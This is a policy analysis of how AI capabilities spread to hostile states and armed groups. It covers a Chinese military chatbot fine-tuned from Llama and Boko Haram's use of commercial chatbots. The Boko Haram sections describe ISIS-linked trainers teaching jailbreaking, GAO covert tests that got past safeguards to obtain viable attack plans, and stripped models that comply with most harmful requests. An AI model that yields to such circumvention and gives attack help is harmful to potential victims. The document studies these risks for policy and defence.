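# The spread of AI capabilities to hostile states and non-state groups, and the limits of international standards

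## What it means for AI to proliferate, and what a standard can bind

AI proliferation is the spread of AI capabilities to actors who did not have them before, whether by transfer, copying, theft, purchase or independent development. The word "proliferation" comes from arms control, where it usually refers to nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and the missiles that carry them. People now apply it to AI because systems that write software, analyse images or steer a drone can serve an enemy army or a criminal gang as well as they serve a business. Criminal gangs, insurgent groups and lone attackers are non-state actors, meaning they act without any state's lawful authority.

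Diplomats have mostly worried about terrorists acquiring autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. The guiding principles from the 2019 United Nations talks on such weapons mention this risk. *Countering the proliferation of artificial intelligence* (2025), in which the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) announced a two-phase research project, called the risks of proliferation underexplored and "somewhat simplified to imply diversion of autonomous weapons". Diversion means that a weapon built for one army ends up with someone else, so the term does not cover a language model that was never built as a weapon and is available on a public website.

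In the project's first phase, in 2025 and 2026, UNIDIR maps how malicious actors could get AI. Its two case studies cover the conversion of commercial drones for combat and the misuse of large language models, the text-trained systems behind chatbots. UNIDIR studies them separately because computing power, data, talent, cost and ease of scaling up matter differently in each. Every additional drone needs its own motors, batteries and assembly, while a language model needs to be uploaded only once. In the second phase, UNIDIR assesses whether existing export controls and arms control agreements can cope with either. In *Open-source AI and its implications for international security*, written for the institute in November, Lopez Conte (2026) judged that policy had yet to keep pace.

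### Why AI is not like a missile

Most of what a trained model can do comes from its weights, the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model. A very large model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Copying the file takes little effort and leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice a theft.

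According to *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025), fission needs rare materials and complex infrastructure, whereas AI models spread cheaply once someone releases the weights. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) argues that inspectors can physically check nuclear plants and flows of material, while people can copy weights instantly and conceal training runs. The claim about concealment is probably too strong for the largest runs, which need data centres full of specialised chips, and few countries have many of those. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) puts the American share of computing power among the world's top 500 AI supercomputers at 75%, and China's at 15%. Training a leading model from scratch therefore leaves a physical trace, but copying or using one leaves almost none. A fraudulent email, for example, looks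 much the same whether or not a model drafted it.

AI is also dual-use. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Addressing the Risks that Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security* explains that in export control, the term covers technology with both civilian and military uses; others extend it to anything that has a good purpose but can also be used for harm. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) gives the example of a system that finds weaknesses in software. Defenders can use the same system to repair those weaknesses that intruders use to break in.

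The same could be said of nearly everything, as SIPRI acknowledges by noting that Toyota's pick-up trucks became the favourite vehicle of the terrorist organisation ISIS. But SIPRI argues that AI differs because it lowers the skill needed for sophisticated attacks, lets a few people operate on a much larger scale, and might allow new kinds of harm. The first two points are better supported. SIPRI's example of a new kind of harm is an experiment in which researchers used generative AI to design toxic molecules, which falls short of an attack.

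### Five routes

How a capability travels depends a good deal on how its developer offers it. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter, and which the developer cannot recall. A hosted model runs on the provider's computers, and customers reach it over the internet. Most developers add safeguards, meaning training, filters and monitoring that should stop a model from helping with harmful tasks. There are five main routes to a capability, and each asks something different of the acquirer:

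- Downloading weights takes an internet connection, storage for the files and access to chips that can run them.
- Renting hosted access takes an account, usually a means of payment, and a way past the provider's identity checks and safeguards.
- Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, takes a large supply of answers from the stronger model and the computing power and staff to train on them.
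- Theft takes a way into the developer's network, or an employee who will help, and afterwards the chips to run whatever the thief has taken.
- Buying chips and components takes money, a seller and, where export rules forbid the sale, a middleman, as well as engineers who can build something from the parts.

The supplier's position after the handover differs sharply between downloading and renting. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, describe open release as a one-way step: a developer can open a closed model at any time but can never close an open one. From then on the developer cannot see who uses the model or trace a misuse back to its source. Safeguards do not hold well either, since a small number of harmful training examples can undo a model's safety training. These are notable admissions, because the framework comes partly from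 Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open-weight models itself. (The other partner, Concordia AI, works on AI safety.)

A provider that hosts a model can watch for abuse, limit how much a customer uses and close accounts. But Tse and colleagues warn against overstating the contrast, because some providers let customers train a hosted model further, which can override the safeguards too.

A capability can also spread through several routes in turn. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines distillation as a process in which a "student" model learns by imitating a more powerful "teacher". A company could rent a hosted model, use it as the teacher and publish the student's weights. A militia that the hosted model's provider would have refused could then download some of the same abilities. The student would be a substitute, meaning another model or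 method that gives an actor roughly the capability that someone has withheld. How much any single restriction achieves depends heavily on whether substitutes exist, and the best open-weight models trail the best hosted ones by only months.

### Having a model and being able to use it

To run the model at a useful speed, the owner of the portable drive has to load the whole terabyte into the memory of specialised chips. One such chip holds only part of it, so the owner needs several, along with the equipment to connect them and somebody who knows how to keep them working. For this reason, Tse and colleagues think that misuse of the largest open-weight models is mainly a risk from well-resourced actors.

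The same framework also contains an opposing argument, that a professional team can strip the safeguards from a model and republish it for people who lack the skill to do so themselves. Both points seem right, and which one matters more depends largely on the model's size. Anyone with a laptop can use a stripped model small enough to run on it, but a model that needs a rack of chips is of little use to them unless somebody else runs it and sells access.

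An acquirer needs more than computing power and skill. An army that wants AI to pick out enemy vehicles needs pictures of those vehicles, taken from the right height and in the right weather. Someone who wants to make a chemical weapon still has to obtain the ingredients and handle them safely. Hacking probably requires the least beyond the model itself, because a computer and a connection are most of the equipment. The United Nations scientific panel makes a similar point about peaceful uses, saying that access to AI tools brings unequal benefits because data, skills and institutions are so unequal.

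Uplift is how much more an actor can do with AI than with its other resources alone. A group that already employs good programmers may get little uplift from a model that writes ordinary code, while a group with none may get a lot. Bengio and colleagues use a related term, marginal risk, for the risk that releasing a model adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. Uplift depends on the actor, whereas marginal risk is assessed for the release, so a model can add little risk overall and still give one group something it badly lacked.

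### Who acquires it, and who counts as hostile

A rich state can use all five routes at once. It can buy chips, pay engineers, run spies and train its own models, so withholding a foreign model may delay it more than limit what it can do. A poor state can download and rent like anybody else but usually lacks the chips and the specialists. The United Nations panel found that even many advanced economies do not have the expertise to assess the most capable models.

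Although North Korea is poor, it runs what the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026), in its annual threat assessment, calls a sophisticated and agile cyber programme. Its thefts of cryptocurrency and other financial crimes bring in at least $1 billion a year. It also uses false credentials to place IT workers in foreign companies, and could place someone in an AI developer the same way.

State-backed hacking groups have a government's money, patience and protection. They can rent hosted models under false names, and their sponsor can deny any connection, which makes it hard to hold the state responsible for what they do.

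Organised armed groups have people and territory but seldom a research staff. The U.S. Intelligence Community estimates that ISIS has between 12,000 and 18,000 members worldwide. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* (May 2026) reports that such groups have historically preferred tools that are cheap, accessible, reliable and easy to adapt, and that many of the feared uses of AI were still hypothetical. These groups will probably adopt consumer chatbots and hobby drones well before anything more exotic.

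A lone attacker has the fewest resources and depends on what others have made easy, but American intelligence considers US-based lone offenders the most likely source of a terrorist attack in the country. Expectations about what individuals and small groups might do with AI have also shifted. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, from October 2026, notes that leading developers and government AI institutes now treat a major cyber, biological or chemical attack with AI as a credible concern. That judgement is about what could happen, so it does not contradict the May finding about what terrorists had actually done.

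A hostile state is one that a particular government or author treats as an adversary, so the label depends on who is using it. The American assessment names China, Russia, Iran and North Korea as threats to US networks, and it also reports that Beijing and Moscow regard Washington and its allies as aggressors hostile to their interests. A rule that Washington presents as non-proliferation can therefore look to Beijing like an attempt to hold China back. A single government can write an order against named adversaries, but a treaty meant to include those adversaries has to prohibit conduct instead, and the prohibition then applies to allies too.

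### Standards, and four tests for them

Broadly, a standard is any rule meant to apply across borders, whether a technical norm, a company's pledge, an export control or a treaty. Voluntary standards bind only those who accept them. Treaties are voluntary in this sense, even though they are law, because a state can decline to join. Imposed standards depend on the power of a state or the UN Security Council to compel compliance. Bengio and colleagues found in February 2026 that most efforts to manage AI risks remained voluntary, although a few jurisdictions had begun to turn some practices into legal requirements.

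Four tests help in judging any of these: participation (who has accepted the rule or falls under it), content (what the rule requires), detection (whether anyone can notice a breach), and enforcement (what happens after a breach is noticed).

Suppose ten countries pledge to stop their companies from selling software that lets a drone follow a person. The country with the biggest seller does not sign, so the pledge fails on participation. That country later joins, but the pledge covers only software for military use and the company sells its product for filming skiers, so the pledge fails on content. The drafters then remove the word "military". But the software is a file and no inspector may look at the company's sales, so nobody learns that a militia has bought a copy, and the pledge fails on detection. Finally, a journalist finds the copy and publishes the invoice. The only remedy in the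 pledge is a discussion at the next annual meeting, so it fails on enforcement.

A standard can still be useful if it does poorly on one test. For example, a company that cares about its reputation may keep a promise that nobody can enforce. Improving a standard on one test can also weaken it on another, since stricter content tends to drive participants away. This tradeoff is especially severe under a consensus rule, which lets any one participating state block a decision.

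All four tests share an underlying problem of whom a rule can address. Treaties apply to states, and export controls and pledges also reach companies, but many of the users who cause the most concern are neither, such as insurgent groups, which do not sign agreements. An international rule can reach such a group only through a government with authority where the group lives, shops or goes online, and that government may be weak, unwilling or the group's sponsor. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) concludes that a proposed ban on autonomous hacking systems would not affect the actors most willing to take risks, namely rogue states and cybercriminals. Compliance would also be hard to check, because a secret method of breaking into computers loses its value once its owner discloses it to an inspector.

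This is a strong argument against relying on the user's consent, but a weaker one against rules in general. Criminals did not agree to explosives laws either, and those laws work partly by binding the people who sell the ingredients. In AI the equivalent sellers are model developers, hosting companies, chip-makers and drone shops. SIPRI doubts that they will do enough unprompted because it sees risk management as a collective action problem, in which a careful company that turns a customer away loses the sale and a careless rival serves that customer anyway. It proposes that governments set minimum standards for all of them. The Security Council went further for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons in 2004, when its Resolution 1540 obliged every state to police non-state actors within its reach.

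## A Chinese military chatbot built on Meta's Llama

Meta, the American company that owns Facebook, publishes the weights of its Llama language models, but its licence forbids military use. In June 2024, six Chinese researchers described in a defence journal how they had turned a Llama model into ChatBIT, a chatbot for military intelligence. Four worked at two civilian universities, the Beijing Institute of Technology and Minzu University. The other two worked at the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces.

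The researchers wanted help with open-source intelligence, which means drawing conclusions from public material such as news reports. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition* that existing language models stated too many falsehoods for this work. So they collected about 100,000 dialogue records online and used them to train LLaMA-13B, a model with 13 billion weights, to answer military questions.

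The paper got little attention abroad until Reuters reported on it that November. The researchers hoped to extend ChatBIT to strategic planning, simulation training and command decisions, according to Dawn's *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (2024), which carried the Reuters story. They did not say whether ChatBIT had entered service, and no operational use is publicly known.

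### How fine-tuning works

Training a language model from scratch takes an enormous amount of text, from which the model learns to predict the next word. Fine-tuning continues that training on a much smaller, specialised collection. For a chatbot, it goes roughly like this:

1. The team gathers questions with good answers, throws out the poor ones and cuts long conversations to a length the model can take in.
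2. The model processes a question and, for each word of the answer in turn, gives a probability to every word that might come next.
3. A program checks the probability *p* that the model gave to the correct word and computes the error as −log *p*. The error is about 0.1 if the model gave the correct word a 90% chance, and about 4.6 if it gave it 1%.
4. The program shifts the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and moves on to the next example.

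After many repetitions, the model answers in the style and vocabulary of the examples and has picked up some of their facts.

LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023) gives the training cost of a different chatbot, Vicuna-13B, which researchers at several universities built from the same Llama model. They trained it on about 70,000 conversations that people had had with ChatGPT and shared online. The training took eight specialised chips one day, or 192 chip-hours, and cost around $300. Meta had used 135,000 chip-hours, about 700 times as many, to train the original model. ChatBIT's training set was similar in size to Vicuna's, so its training was probably cheap too.

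Two techniques make it even cheaper to adapt and run a model. *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (Cheung, 2024) describes low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. Many of the tables of weights in LLaMA-13B have 5,120 rows and 5,120 columns, or about 26 million numbers. The addition to each is the product of two thin tables, typically 5,120 by 8 and 8 by 5,120, which together hold about 82,000 numbers, so the team trains only 0.3% as many. Engineers can also store each weight less precisely. At four bits per weight, a 13-billion-weight model takes up 6.5 gigabytes and runs on a good laptop.

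Other Chinese institutions were experimenting with Llama at about the same time. Researchers at AVIC, a state-owned aircraft maker, used Llama 2 to choose settings for jamming enemy radar while a second AI system adjusted the tactics from moment to moment. Cheung reports that this raised the reward score in their simulation by about 25–31%. Researchers define such scores themselves, so the gain is weak evidence of how the jammer would perform against real radar. At NORINCO, an arms maker under US sanctions, researchers explored using Llama 2 to direct simulated troops in training exercises.

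### The 90% figure

The frequent press claim that ChatBIT achieved about 90% of the performance of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, seems to be a mistake. In their abstract, Zhang and colleagues compare ChatBIT only with Vicuna-13B. ChatBIT scored 2.4 points higher on a measure called BLEU, and between 1.6 and 3.2 points higher on three versions of another called ROUGE.

Both measures count the words and phrases that an answer shares with a reference answer, which makes them a poor test of accuracy. If the reference is "The laboratory is in Maryland", then "The laboratory is in Virginia" matches four words out of five and is still wrong. A model trained on military dialogues learns how such answers are phrased, so it can score higher without being more accurate. Cheung describes two questions that ChatBIT answered better than Vicuna, one of them about the US Army Research Laboratory. But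 the researchers chose those examples, and two answers are far too few to estimate how often ChatBIT gets things wrong.

The 90% figure comes from Vicuna's developers, LMSYS. In March 2023 they used GPT-4 to score answers to 80 questions out of ten, and Vicuna's total was 638 against ChatGPT's 693, or 92%. LMSYS called the exercise "fun and non-scientific" and noted that GPT-4 was not very good at judging mathematics and code. Cheung then wrote that Vicuna had allegedly reached roughly 90% of GPT-4's performance, although the comparison was with ChatGPT. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese researchers build military AI using Meta’s open-source Llama model* applied the figure to ChatBIT itself.

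Meta's own criticism of ChatBIT was also weak. Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, called 100,000 records "a drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of words, or pieces of words, used to train most models. But that compares fine-tuning with training from scratch. Vicuna's developers fine-tuned Llama on fewer examples than the ChatBIT team used and clearly improved it. Still, Pineau was probably right that so few records could not add much new ability.

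### Meta's licence under the four tests

Meta's acceptable use policy is a private standard for everyone who uses its models. Its strength is its content, which rules out use for "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage" and so clearly applies to a chatbot for military intelligence.

A licence works as a contract and binds only those who accept it. Meta at first offered LLaMA only to researchers who applied for it, but somebody leaked the weights online about a week after the release in February 2023, and anyone could then copy them without accepting the licence. Reuters identified ChatBIT's base model as the later Llama 2, which Meta offered for general download, while Zhang and colleagues called it "LLaMA-13B", the name of the leaked version. Meta could still claim copyright against somebody who never accepted the licence, but whether copyright protects weights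 is unsettled.

Meta could identify the breach only because the researchers had named their base model in a journal, which they did not have to do. In a joint report on Chinese models, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on the CCP warned that a user can download a model once, rename it and pass it on inside other products without disclosing its origin. The committees were worried about Chinese models in American companies, but Chinese users can hide the origin of American models in the same way.

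The Llama 2 licence was also hard to enforce. Meta could end the agreement after a breach, and the user then had to delete the model, but neither termination nor a court judgment would disable existing copies. Disputes went to the courts of California, which have much less power over a Chinese military institute than over a company with American customers or bank accounts. Foreign states and their agencies are immune from most lawsuits in the United States, so Meta would first have to show that an exception applied. If it won, it would have to ask a Chinese court to enforce the judgment. No treaty obliges China to do so, and Chinese law lets a court refuse on grounds of national security.

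Cheung calls such restrictions "paper tigers". That is a fair description of their effect on the PLA, but a bit harsh for licences in general, since a business that wants to sell in America has good reasons to obey one.

Meta told Reuters that any use by the PLA was unauthorised and contrary to its policy. It also said the alleged role of "a single, and outdated, version" of an American model was irrelevant, given how much China was investing in AI. A few days later, in November 2024, Meta announced that US defence and national security agencies and contractors such as Lockheed Martin and Palantir could use Llama. It later extended the offer to allied governments.

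Until then, Meta had forbidden military use of Llama by any country. The exception made permission depend on whose army it was, so it was harder to present the policy as a general norm against military use. Still, a company may choose its customers, and there is an obvious argument for not denying one's own government something that its rivals already have.

### What the PLA asks for now

The PLA was already asking suppliers for Chinese models when Reuters reported on ChatBIT. In October 2024 it published a notice seeking the Beijing developer Zhipu's GLM models for a military office network, according to IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026), which summarises procurement records from the House report.

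In 2025 the PLA came to favour models from DeepSeek, another Chinese developer. Reuters found a dozen PLA tenders that year that indicated the use of DeepSeek models and only one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen models (Taipei Times, 2025). In *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, Cheung and Lau (2025) counted dozens of documents over six months, but noted that these are a tiny share of the total because the PLA's procurement platform carries around 25,000 notices a day. Private firms won most of the contracts. One of the largest went to Shanxi 100 Trust, which builds its computing equipment mainly on Huawei processors.

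The requests vary widely. McFaul and Bresnick's April 2026 paper *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* describes an August 2025 request for a DeepSeek system to translate documents, analyse flight paths and compare images. Another request was for a system to command a group of unmanned vehicles. A unit in Anhui Province wanted a cyber range, a practice network for hackers and defenders, that would work with DeepSeek on "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration".

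The PLA has since widened its choice of models. In May 2026 it asked for comments on a project that would run the Chinese models DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and MiniMax on an internal network without internet access. Open weights let an army use a model without sending secrets to its developer, whether that developer is Meta or DeepSeek.

All this is stronger evidence that the PLA wants AI tools than that it uses them. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. Most had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they were for experiments, and none was for a major weapons system. The data excluded classified purchases, so the real programme could be considerably larger. The House committees did not identify a live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek.

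A few sources come closer to documenting actual use. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) reports that Unit 61716, which conducts psychological warfare against Taiwan, has worked with a Chinese firm on a system that runs on DeepSeek. *Artificial Eyes*, a June 2025 study by the threat intelligence company Recorded Future, judged it likely that the PLA was using DeepSeek for intelligence, because a defence contractor claimed to have supplied such a model. It also warned that sellers tend to exaggerate.

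According to Cheung and Lau, specialists at a PLA artillery and air defence academy consider DeepSeek's R1 model too large for small autonomous platforms. They think DeepSeek's V3 model suits those platforms better but sometimes produces unstable or over-aggressive suggestions, including when assigning targets.

### How much the American model mattered

There is a good case that ChatBIT hardly mattered. Meta had released LLaMA-13B sixteen months before the paper appeared, along with versions several times larger. Chinese researchers complained that Llama had been trained on too little Chinese text and contained little military knowledge. The ChatBIT team compared its prototype with only one other old model, and four months later the PLA was asking for GLM by name. If Meta had never published Llama, the same six people could have fine-tuned a Chinese model instead, probably with a delay of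 a few months at most. Meta seems to have been right on this narrow point when it called the episode irrelevant, though it had an obvious interest in saying so.

Chinese military systems still drew on American work, however. In May 2025 a PLA laboratory asked for sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which US export rules bar from sale to China, to run research with "DeepSeek-70B" and a Qwen model. "DeepSeek-70B" is probably the 70-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek made by fine-tuning Meta's Llama 3.3 on answers from R1 and published that January. If so, a PLA laboratory was still planning to use a version of Llama half a year after the ChatBIT affair.

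Chinese military researchers have also used closed American models, whose weights cannot be downloaded. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents, in which distillation from OpenAI and Anthropic models was common. Researchers in one PLA unit used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to summarise sensitive military source code, then trained a domestic model on the summaries to run inside military networks. Keeping weights closed would therefore not have entirely prevented Chinese military researchers from using American models.

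The argument for a lasting weakness is that others could easily do the same. A small team adapted a published model for a purpose its developer had forbidden, probably for very little money, and the licence could not stop them. The same method becomes more useful as models improve. Many of the better models now come from China. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) reports that by March 2026 developers had made more than 100,000 variants of Qwen on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. DeepSeek released R1 under a licence that does not restrict military use, so an army can fine-tune it without breaching the licence.

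Llama was mostly a convenience for China. It would matter more to actors with no AI industry of their own, such as a poorer state or an armed group with a few capable programmers. They can download the same Chinese models that the PLA asks for.

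## Boko Haram's use of commercial chatbots

Former members of Boko Haram, a jihadist movement that has fought the Nigerian state since 2009, say it used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek, and paid for subscriptions to several of them. Anyone can open these chatbots in a browser, so the group did not need to download or adapt a model.

Antonia Juelich of the University of Cambridge gathered this testimony for *God Has Helped Us, and So Will AI*, a study whose title quotes a former commander. When it came out on 10 July 2026, public evidence on terrorists' use of AI mostly concerned propaganda and recruitment, as ASIS's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant* points out. Juelich's interviewees said the group asked chatbots for help with practical military problems.

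Boko Haram is best known abroad for kidnapping 276 schoolgirls from the town of Chibok in 2014. It pledged allegiance to ISIS in 2015 and split a year later. One faction, Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP), remains aligned with ISIS. Its rival is Jamā'at Ahl as-Sunnah lid-Da'wah wa'l-Jihād (JAS).

### The interviews

Juelich held 57 face-to-face interviews in north-east Nigeria with 27 former members of the two factions, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. The interviewees included mid-level commanders and technical specialists, ADF Magazine reports. Such people rarely talk to researchers, and in MCAC's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026), Juelich attributed the access to almost a decade of work on the group.

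Press accounts differ on when the interviews took place. Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026) gives 2025 and 2026, while Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) gives 2023 and 2024, with some in 2025. The later dates fit better, because interviewees described training sessions as late as 2025. According to ADF Magazine, though, the interviewees were last involved with the groups in 2024, so some of them may have heard about the latest sessions from others. Either way, the testimony is about the chatbots of 2023 to 2025, which were much less capable than today's and had different safeguards.

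There are some reasons to trust these accounts. Juelich spoke to each person about twice on average, which gives an interviewer a chance to check whether a story changes. Members of rival factions, who had learned from different trainers, also described similar arrangements, and it is hard to see why they would have agreed on a false story.

Testimony can't prove what a chatbot answered or whether the answer was right. The companies' logs would be the best evidence of its answers. Former fighters may also have reasons to slant their accounts, such as seeming useful to the officials who will decide their future or shifting blame for a bomb onto a chatbot. And testimony from 27 former members can't show how common AI use is among current members.

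### How the factions organised it

Former ISWAP members told Juelich that foreign operatives repeatedly visited their camps between 2023 and 2025 to train selected commanders to use chatbots. One session brought together around 30 to 50 leaders and chosen fighters from across the faction's territory. The trainers supplied laptops, set up accounts, taught commanders how to phrase questions and gave follow-up help. According to *Boko Haram exploited US and Chinese AI chatbots for attacks* (Chow, 2026), the laptops came with encryption software and a VPN, a service that hides a user's location.

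The trainers also taught jailbreaking, or getting a model to answer a request that its safeguards should refuse. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* reports that ISIS has offered such training since 2023. JAS members said they had also received AI training through other jihadist contacts. Juelich thinks armed groups share this knowledge through the same channels they have long used to share weapons skills and battlefield tactics.

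Both factions then set up specialist AI units behind the front line. CounterVortex's *Nigerian jihadists turn to AI*, which draws on reporting by The New Humanitarian, describes their staff as trusted people from senior operational and technical jobs, including bomb-makers, gun specialists and engineers. The units managed the accounts and subscriptions, with help from ISIS-linked contacts outside Nigeria, and trained other commanders.

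Ordinary fighters generally could not use the chatbots directly. They passed questions to a commander or a member of the unit, who put them to a chatbot and sent back the answers. This was probably slower than giving everybody a phone, but it let the leadership control what people asked and meant that somebody with technical experience saw the answers first. The unit could also lose a member and still keep its accounts and methods.

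Members' questions covered most of what an armed group does. Before an attack, they asked about captured military hardware, faulty weapons and explosives. *Boko Haram’s AI Use Signals Wider Security Threat* (2026) summarises a New York Times story on the study, which also lists translating technical information, logistics and modifying motorcycles to jump defensive trenches among the uses. Members also described asking for tactical advice during operations and afterwards reviewing what had gone wrong.

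All of these uses were conventional. Some former members said they were open to mass-casualty weapons, but the study does not describe the group using AI to pursue them.

### Use, improvement and harm

The evidence is quite different for each of three claims about Boko Haram: that it used AI, that AI improved its operations, and that AI increased the harm it did.

The evidence that Boko Haram used AI is strong. Several people from rival factions described the same tools and the same kind of unit, and the claim is technically plausible because the products are cheap and work in a browser. By contrast, GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, describes AI use by terrorist groups in Africa as emerging and not very sophisticated. That may still be true of most groups there, but Juelich's evidence on these two factions is more direct. It is stronger evidence that the units existed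 than of how much of the fighting they influenced.

It is less certain whether AI improved the group's operations. One former fighter recalled sending 200 men into an attack and losing 60, then learning with AI's help that it sometimes makes sense to send only 20. Another credited AI with making the group's bombs more powerful. These gains are plausible, and the people reporting them were in a position to notice. But Juelich did not measure the improvement, and does not claim that AI enabled any attack that would otherwise have been impossible.

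The foreign trainers are the main difficulty in judging how much the chatbots helped. If a raid goes better after an experienced ISIS operative visits with a laptop, the improvement could come from the operative or the chatbot. The group was also learning from its own losses, and even without a chatbot, a commander who has just lost 60 of 200 men may well reconsider how many to send.

The evidence that AI increased the harm is weak, although the violence did rise after the training began. *Unseen advances, quiet offensives* (Samuel, 2025) counted more than 300 incidents in the region by mid-2025 and at least 16 military bases overrun by ISWAP. ISS's *Boko Haram’s intelligence networks fuel its deadly resurgence* attributes over 200 attacks and at least 500 deaths to the offensive ISWAP launched at the start of that year.

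Both sources also offer other explanations, however. ISS, an African security think tank, emphasises the espionage that generally precedes the attacks, while Samuel emphasises the limits of the Nigerian military's response. The group has also begun to use armed drones. If most of Juelich's interviewees had left the group by the end of 2024, they couldn't have seen from the inside what drove its 2025 offensive.

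Better operations do not always mean more victims. Sending 20 men on a raid instead of 200 mainly reduces the group's own losses, though the men who survive can fight again. To isolate the effect of AI, a researcher would have to compare similar raids by commanders with and without access to it, and neither Boko Haram nor the Nigerian army is likely to share the necessary records.

### What chatbots will answer

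Former members said the chatbots sometimes refused their requests, but that trained users worked around the refusals or switched accounts. Tests by outsiders make these claims plausible.

In the spring of 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, covertly tested the four most-used platforms, Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini (*Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans*, 2026). Staff randomly assigned two platforms to a scenario about a homemade bomb and two to an attack on the electrical grid. All four at some point refused, removed information or suspended an account. The testers used common techniques to get past these safeguards, and each platform produced an attack plan in under 12 hours.

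GAO then checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts. One expert was a bomb squad commander at a big-city fire department, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026), which covered the report's release on 18 November. GAO concluded that the information was enough to plan and carry out an attack. It did not disclose which platform produced each plan.

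The investigators ran the test only once on each platform, so the results cannot rank the platforms. They do suggest that a determined tester usually succeeds, because all four platforms failed, which would happen only one time in sixteen if each had an even chance of resisting. A run could last for hours and include many attempts, so the test does not measure how often a chatbot gives a harmful answer to a single question.

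Tech Against Terrorism, an online watchdog that the UN's counter-terrorism directorate supports, measured something closer to that. It put questions to 27 models, 23 of them open-weight and four closed, and graded nearly 2,500 answers. *Guardrails Under Test*, an account of the pilot published by West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, explains that each question stood alone, with no follow-up and no jailbreak. *Guardrails Under Test* therefore treats its figures as lower bounds. Some of the results were:

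- About a third of the answers gave usable help, which DW puts more exactly at 32%.
- The models fully refused 57% of the time. In another 15% of cases they opened with a refusal or warning and then gave the content anyway.
- When the testers changed only the stated purpose of a request, from openly harmful to research, compliance rose from 17% to 42%.
- The models refused about 80% of questions about explosives, but complied with roughly two-thirds of those about operational security, agentic planning and autonomous operations.

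The last result is the most relevant to Boko Haram, because an armed group spends far more time on planning and security than on designing bombs. Developers seem to have protected best against the questions they expected.

The sample included two open-weight models with their safeguards deliberately removed, which complied with 89% and 100% of requests. If every model received the same number of questions, and all the compliant answers from these two counted as usable help, the other 25 models gave usable help about 27% of the time. Most of those 25 were also open-weight, so even this lower figure is weak evidence of how the big hosted chatbots behave.

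An open-weight model that still has its safeguards can be as safe as a closed one. The safest models in the pilot were Claude, which is closed, and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, with China's MiniMax close behind. The clearer divide was between models with safeguards and models without them.

Claude also did well in a third test. In late 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate and CNN posed as 13-year-old boys planning violence. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* reports that eight of the ten chatbots were willing to help, and that only Claude reliably discouraged the user. But GAO got an attack plan from each of the four platforms it tested, including Claude. A chatbot's response to a first request is evidently a poor guide to what a trained and patient user can get from it. According to their former colleagues, Boko Haram's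 AI units had such users.

An open-weight model with its safeguards removed spares the user the work of getting past refusals, and there is no provider to notice the misuse. But removing the safeguards can make a model perform worse, and a large model needs hardware that few camps in the bush are likely to have. With subscriptions and people who knew how to get past refusals, Boko Haram could use stronger models without running them itself.

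### From an answer to an attack

A harmful answer from a chatbot provides uplift only if it is correct and contains something the group did not already know and could not easily have found. Someone must then obtain the materials, do the work competently and carry out the attack before the authorities intervene.

Tech Against Terrorism tried to deal with the second of these conditions. For each request, an automated system ran equivalent web searches and gathered what a competent person could have found in a similar amount of time. The graders then compared this with the model's answer. On weapons questions, 15 of the 27 models exceeded what was publicly available at least once, and nine gave technically accurate instructions that somebody could act on. One such answer out of about 90 was enough to put a model on either list, so these counts say little about frequency. (ICCT, a counter-terrorism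 institute in The Hague, describes the benchmark as showing that a third of the models gave useful help, but the figure refers to a third of the answers.)

This measures how much information a model adds to a web search, not how much a particular group gains, which depends on who reads the answer. Boko Haram already had bomb-makers, so a basic explanation would have taught them little. But experienced people can ask better questions and are more likely to spot a wrong answer, which could kill a beginner who followed it. "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy," one former fighter told Juelich. The fighter may have overestimated chatbots, but the remark suggests why a specialist would want one.

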